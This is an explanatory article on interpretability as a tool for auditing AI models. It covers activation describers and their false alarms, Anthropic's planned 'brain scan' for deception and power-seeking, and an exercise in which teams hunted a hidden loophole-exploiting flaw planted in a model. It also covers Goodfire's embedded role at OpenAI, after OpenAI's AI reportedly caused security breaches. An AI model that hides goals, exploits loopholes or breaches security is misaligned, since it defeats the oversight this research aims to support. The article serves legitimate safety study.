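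The most convincing tests use information that is not in the prompt. A describer given activations from a conversation about chemistry could infer "the model is thinking about chemistry" from traces of the words, but inferring that the model has a secret aim is much harder. Karvonen and colleagues reported in December 2025 that describers could recover information that finetuning had put into a model, including harmful tendencies, even though the describers had never been trained on activations from finetuned models.

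*The pragmatic interpretability trap* points out two faults in NLAs. One is that the describer can hallucinate, reporting thoughts that the original model never had. The training method helps explain this, because when a description mixes true and invented sentences, the second model can ignore the invented ones and still rebuild the activation well. A good reconstruction score therefore doesn't prove that every sentence is true.

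The other fault is that nobody can trace a describer's sentence back to the part of the activation that produced it. With a sparse autoencoder, researchers can calculate exactly how an activation led to a feature, even if the feature's label is wrong. A describer puts another large language model between the activation and the explanation, and that model is at least as hard to understand as the one under study.

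Even a low rate of false reports would be a serious problem in an audit. Suppose one activation in 10,000 reflects a plan to deceive, and the describer always reports it but also falsely reports such a plan for 1 per cent of the others. The describer would raise about 101 alarms per 10,000 activations, and only one would be real. The alarms could still be useful leads if researchers check them another way, such as by steering the model or changing the prompt.

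### Anthropic's "MRI for AI"

In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out one of the field's most ambitious goals, a "brain scan" for AI models that would probably find many kinds of problem, including deception, power-seeking and weaknesses that let users get around safeguards. Developers would scan a model, train it to fix the problems and scan it again. Amodei bet strongly that interpretability would reach this point within five to ten years. Anthropic's nearer goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

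Amodei agreed that single neurons are unreadable, and described most of those in language models as an "incoherent pastiche" of words and concepts. Anthropic had therefore used sparse autoencoders, which found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, in which case 30 million would be at most 3 per cent of them. If Cammarata is right about neurons, completing the list of features may be the wrong goal.

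Amodei also described an exercise in which one team gave a model a hidden flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and other teams tried to find it. Several succeeded, and some of them used interpretability tools productively. This was encouraging, but the teams knew there was a flaw to find. A scan of a new model would also have to show when nothing is seriously wrong, which is much harder.

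Amodei urged speed because he thought extremely capable AI might arrive in 2026 or 2027, before the scan was ready. With 2027 now less than a month away, the Sonnet 4.5 audit is probably the best example of what Anthropic's approach can do. It uncovered an important problem in a leading model, but the researchers were testing a suspicion they already had, whereas a scan is supposed to find problems that nobody suspects. The J-lens and the other tools that Anthropic's researchers published in 2026 make more of a model's intermediate steps readable, but they don't yet amount to such a scan. Mowshowitz (2026) says in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Anthropic has also promised independent evaluators the same access as its employees. This would make sense if the company doesn't expect interpretability alone to show whether its models are safe.

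### Goodfire's agents and its work with OpenAI

Goodfire accepts the sceptics' argument for automation but rejects most of their other arguments. Cammarata wants what he calls "rapid normal science" on the original network. Researchers would look at neurons and circuits, watch how data flows through them, and have large numbers of AI agents run experiments to test the resulting explanations.

This plan depends on agents because it requires so many experiments. Qwen3-32B has 1.6 million neurons, or 3.2 million poles. If each pole needed 50 ten-minute experiments, a person working full-time would need over 13,000 years to run them, without studying any interactions. Agents can work in parallel, as they did when they wrote and tested the descriptions for Tigges and colleagues. But the plan will succeed only if the combined results are more useful than millions of accurate descriptions. Goodfire's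 *on optimism for interpretability* describes a long-term hope that people will design AI systems intentionally, which would require knowing how to change the mechanisms as well as describe them.

OpenAI has taken a strong interest in this work. In the summer of 2026 its staff were trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke to Goodfire several times, and OpenAI explored buying it for more than $5 billion, according to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*. Goodfire reportedly turned the offer down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. The Information also reported, in *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's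 research.

On 16 November the two companies announced a partnership instead. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Goodfire as one of four outside organisations that will examine its models. The others are Transluce and two groups that test AI systems for dangerous behaviour, Apollo Research and METR. Goodfire will place interpretability researchers at OpenAI and use its own software to analyse the models' internals. The researchers' main job is to monitor training runs, find the causes of problems and improve alignment.

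Goodfire's role differs from an independent inspector's because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some of what it learns. Apollo, by contrast, plans two public reports on whether models could secretly work against their developers, and OpenAI can't demand cuts just because a finding is unfavourable. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's part looks a lot like contract work, though he is glad OpenAI is getting more help with interpretability. The programme as a whole has also drawn complaints. Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appears much more restrictive.

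The deal shows that OpenAI thinks Goodfire's tools are worth trying, but not that they work better than others. Training runs should be a good place to try them. Shone and Dunlap found hidden behaviours by comparing neurons in a finetuned model with the same neurons in the original. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, so Goodfire could compare an earlier copy with a later one and look for neurons that changed when a problem appeared. The most convincing result would be if Goodfire found a problem this way before OpenAI's ordinary tests did.
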